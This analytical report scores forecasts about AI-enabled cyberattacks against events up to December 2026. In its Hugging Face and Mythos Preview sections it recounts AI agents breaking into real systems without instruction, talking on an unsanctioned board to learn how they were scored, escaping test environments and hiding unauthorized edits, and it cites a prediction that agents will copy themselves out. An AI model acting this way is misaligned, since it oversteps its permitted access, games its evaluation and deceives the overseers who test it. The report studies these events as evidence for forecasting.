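The scale's ranges make it possible to score the agency's main forecasts, at least provisionally:

| Published | Forecast | Probability | Record by December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | 95% or more | Attacks increased, but nobody has measured AI's part | Under 0.01 if AI contributed |
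| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 25–35% | No publicly known case | 0.06–0.12 |
| May 2025 | To 2027, AI adds to attacks through existing methods rather than new ones | 80–90% | True so far | 0.01–0.04 if it holds |
| May 2025 | To 2027, AI tools let more kinds of attackers break into systems | 80–90% | True so far | 0.01–0.04 if it holds |
| May 2025 | To 2027, someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks | 25–35% | Disputed | 0.42–0.56 if yes, 0.06–0.12 if no |

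Some of these forecasts were very safe, which makes the low scores less impressive. Criminals were already using AI for phishing by January 2024, so AI was almost certain to add something to the threat. The agency deserves more credit for expecting existing methods to drive the increase. In its 2023 annual review, it already thought AI was more likely to amplify existing threats than to create wholly new ones in the short term, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

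The forecast about automated attacks is the hardest to score, because "advanced" has no agreed meaning. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, July 2026) described an extortion attack called JadePuffer, in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the security company that uncovered it, thought someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But the attack was hardly advanced, even if it was automated. An analyst at another company noticed that the AI might have invented the bitcoin address and had failed to encrypt the victim's data in a recoverable way. If so, a victim who paid would not have recovered the data, and the attacker might not have received the money.

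### The RAND question

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which opened on December 19, 2025, had much stricter rules. It covered attacks before July 1, 2026 on critical infrastructure in any of the G20's 19 member countries. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved no, for a Brier score of 0.0016.

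The question required little use of AI. An AI-written phishing email could be enough if credible reports called the attack "AI-enabled". The question also required fairly little damage. A two-hour outage at a hospital or power company was enough, and losses above $1 million could be too. However, a government, a major security company or a similar body had to link the attacker to a state, so attacks by ordinary criminals did not count. Spying that caused no disruption did not count either.

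Like Metaculus' final 1% on deepfakes, the 4% came too late to be a good test of the crowd's foresight. It may mostly have reflected doubt about how RAND would classify attacks that had already happened. The December forecast, made with six months to go, would be a better test, but RAND's archive shows the earlier forecasts only on a chart, without figures. The 67 forecasters made 327 forecasts, or about five each, so many of them probably changed their minds.

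The outcome is also only moderate evidence that no such attack took place. If there had been five, and investigators had a one in four chance of documenting both the use of AI and the state responsible for each one in time, the chance that none would count would be 0.75⁵, or about 24%.

Seven weeks after the deadline, American agencies warned of a threat close to the one in the question. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to probe Siemens controllers in the United States. These controllers run pumps and other machinery at energy, water and farming companies. The agencies called this "an active threat", but they described only reconnaissance and preparation, and did not know who the hackers were. Even if the warning had come in June, the activity it described would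 not have counted under RAND's rules.

### Anthropic's report of a spying campaign

RAND's background to the question cites the best-known case of 2025. That November, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used AI to carry out about 80–90% of a spying campaign with little human help. The AI had looked for weaknesses in targets' systems, broken in and extracted data. Anthropic said it was the first publicly known case of its kind.

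Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would have let others look for the same attackers. They also said the campaign relied mostly on common hacking tools. Anthropic acknowledged that its model, Claude, had exaggerated some results and invented some login details. The attackers tried about 30 targets and got into only a few.

The 80–90% figure can also be misread as a measure of the AI's autonomy. It describes how much of the work the AI did, and the rest may have included the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and when to go further. A campaign that would fail without its human operators is not autonomous in the sense most readers would assume.

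If Anthropic's account is right, the British agency's January 2024 forecast was too cautious, because the campaign fell within its two-year window and AI was already doing work that the agency had expected to depend on human expertise. But the agency had written that such help would probably go to attackers who were already capable, which fits a state-backed group. Its May 2025 forecast that skilled people would have to stay involved fits the campaign well.

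### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

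Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, lost control of security evaluations that summer, and their models reached real systems, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most of these cases the models got in by basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

No developer, skeptic, superforecaster or domain expert seems to have put a date or a probability on such an attack in advance. The British agency's assessments covered what human attackers would do with AI. RAND's question required a link to a state, so the Hugging Face break-in could not have counted even if it had happened a month earlier and caused an outage. Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for "model autonomy", but that rating measures what a model can do, not whether it will attack anyone.

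Anthropic had published the clearest early sign of July's break-in, and Lewis Silkin (2026) summarized it in June. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had escaped from a secured test environment, built an exploit to gain broad internet access and posted the details on public websites. In another case the model had edited files without permission and hidden the changes. Anthropic did not turn these test observations into a forecast, but they should have made a break-in like July's seem more likely.

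A month or two before the Hugging Face break-in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI might cause a major disaster. The most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors don't require a malicious human, so some panelists had at least considered AI causing harm without one. But the disasters they had in mind were far larger than the break-in.

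The episode also makes the forecast about fully automated attacks harder to score. No person directed the agents, so the attack seems to have been fully automated, but whether it was "advanced" is debatable if the agents got in by basic means. The agency was also writing about tools that attackers would develop, whereas these agents belonged to a company testing its own models. If the break-in counted anyway, "unlikely" would get a poor Brier score of about 0.42 to 0.56.

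The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) that by its 2027 edition an AI agent will copy itself out of its environment and keep running after someone shuts down the original. It also predicts that an AI-led attack will steal a leading developer's complete model. It gives no probabilities for these predictions, but it does publish its record. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 48% came fully true. In 2025 it predicted that an AI-driven attack or deepfake would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. It graded that prediction partly right because the UN Security Council took up AI risks in September 2026. That grade is generous, since there was no sign that an attack had prompted the discussion.

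### Attacks since September 2026

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. On September 22 Martin reported that software makers had since released fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. The British agency reported the "marked rise" since September only on November 24. Its experts apparently took up to two months to recognize the change, so a report of no rise is weak evidence that a rise has not begun.

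The agency attributed the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. People originally built these programs to test their own defenses. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

This increase looks much like the one the agency had forecast. Martin quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The AI agents' tools also do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't do before. But the agents work faster than human attackers, try every option and cost little. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions may be stealthier. *UK Cyber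 Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later use.

Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, had argued in September that automation would help attackers first. An attacking program can easily check whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't. A defending program often has no such check, and a mistake can shut down the systems it is protecting, so a person has to approve each step. The agency nevertheless maintained in its November annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks and can change them. The two views are compatible if attackers can use their advantage immediately and defenders need years to use theirs.

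The FBI's notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (December 5, 2026) describes a similar pattern, with AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (A presidential order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI, so the title does not mean that the attackers have unusually powerful models.) The attacks typically combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system.

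The FBI listed the word "artex" in network traffic as one possible sign of an attack. A careful attacker would remove it, so investigators will most often recognize AI use by careless attackers and may undercount attacks that use AI. They could also overcount by mistaking technical faults for attacks. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that widespread outages had hit American agencies and Microsoft platforms in the weeks before the warning, and that officials blamed most of them on technical faults. The FBI named no victims or culprits in its warning. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

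According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but nobody has established how many. A single break-in at a company that stores data for others can also produce many reports, so the number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

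### Counts, surveys and losses

The longer-running statistics measure attacks or losses but don't identify what caused them. Surveys cover AI directly, but their results depend on what respondents believe happened to them.

| Figure | Earlier | Later | Does it identify AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nationally significant" incidents in the UK | 89 in the year to August 2024 | 204 in the year to August 2025 | No |
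| Organizations that ransomware groups named as victims | 6,129 in 2024 | More than 6,500 in part of 2025 | No |
| Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI | $10.3 billion in 2022 | Nearly $21 billion in 2025 | No |
| British IT decision-makers reporting an AI-driven attack | 12% in 2025 | 25% in 2026 | By the respondents' own judgment |

The increase in the first row, which comes from Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, fits poorly with the forecast that AI would increase attacks. The number of nationally significant attacks more than doubled before the powerful hacking models of 2026 existed, and then stopped growing. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate was still about four a week at the UK cyber agency's 2026 conference, and that hostile governments were behind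 most of the incidents. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have kept rising as the models improved.

Ransomware groups publish the names of victims to pressure them, and SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* used these lists for the second row. The lists leave out victims who paid quickly, may include false claims, and don't show how the attackers got in. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into a network. The British agency expected AI to matter most in this area, though attackers were already getting faster at exploiting flaws before AI could help much.

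Databarracks, which sells backup and recovery services, polled 500 people for the survey in the last row, according to CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks*. The margin of error on the 25% is about four points, so the rise is probably not due to chance. But managers usually can't tell whether AI wrote a phishing email, and a year of news about AI hacking may have made them more likely to suspect it. As background, RAND cites an October 2025 survey in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organizations reported an AI-powered attack in the past year, about four times the 12% that Databarracks found in 2025. The surveys covered different organizations, but such a large gap suggests that the answers also depend on what people count as an AI attack.

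### Forecasts still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made predictions that can be checked against official statistics. In a survey from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists forecast the losses that Americans will report to the FBI if AI progresses slowly through 2030, and if it progresses rapidly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers. The last row shows the losses if they kept growing at their average rate from 2022 to 2025, about 27% a year.

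| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Recent growth continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

If losses kept growing at the recent rate, they would fall between the two forecasts in 2026 and exceed both by 2031. The panel therefore expects growth to slow even if AI progresses rapidly, although it gives a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in that case. A total of $27 billion for 2026 would not be evidence that AI had made cybercrime worse. A total of $31 billion or more would be better evidence, but not proof, because the FBI's figure also includes scams that involve no hacking. Many panelists expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages, to be a main cause of losses.

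Panelists also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The damage threshold is nearly five times the total losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050. Their overall chance by 2031 is therefore roughly 16% for the experts (0.62 × 0.25) and 18% for the superforecasters. If no such event happens by then, that will be only weak evidence against their forecasts, because a skeptic who gave a 2% chance would have assigned that outcome only about 1.2 times the probability the experts did.

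The panel's 50% forecast of a government restriction by 2030 is also still open. The forecast covers only restrictions on the initial release of an AI system. The institute has ruled that the American directive of June 12 does not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

The British agency has made new forecasts for 2028. According to Martin, it considers criminals "highly likely" (80–90%) to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by then. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds that attackers are "likely" (55–75%) to use AI to exploit known flaws in that infrastructure's old technology on a large scale. The most urgent warning came in November from the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, who spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. His warning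 is harder to score because "real prospect" is not a term on the government's scale.

### Whose picture fits so far

The British agency's forecast fits the evidence best. The agency expected AI to make familiar attacks faster and more common, and investigators in the UK and the United States described this pattern in late 2026. Its main possible error was giving fully automated attacks a low probability.

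Anthropic was right in April that hacking abilities would soon spread, but no measured loss is large enough to show that the consequences have been severe. The security professionals who expected no immediate change were right for about four months. RAND's forecasters were right that no documented state attack with AI would disrupt critical infrastructure by July, but that forecast did not cover the criminals who seem to account for part of the autumn's rise.

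This ranking could change once the annual figures for the period are out. The FBI usually publishes its yearly total in the spring, so the 2026 losses should be available in 2027. The British figures will take longer. The annual review that contains NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) covers the 12 months to August 31, 2026, just before the rise began, and the next review is not due until late 2027. Even then, the totals will not separate AI's contribution from other influences on crime. To measure that contribution, investigators would have to record in each case whether the attacker used AI, which steps the AI carried out, and whether the attack would probably have succeeded without it.
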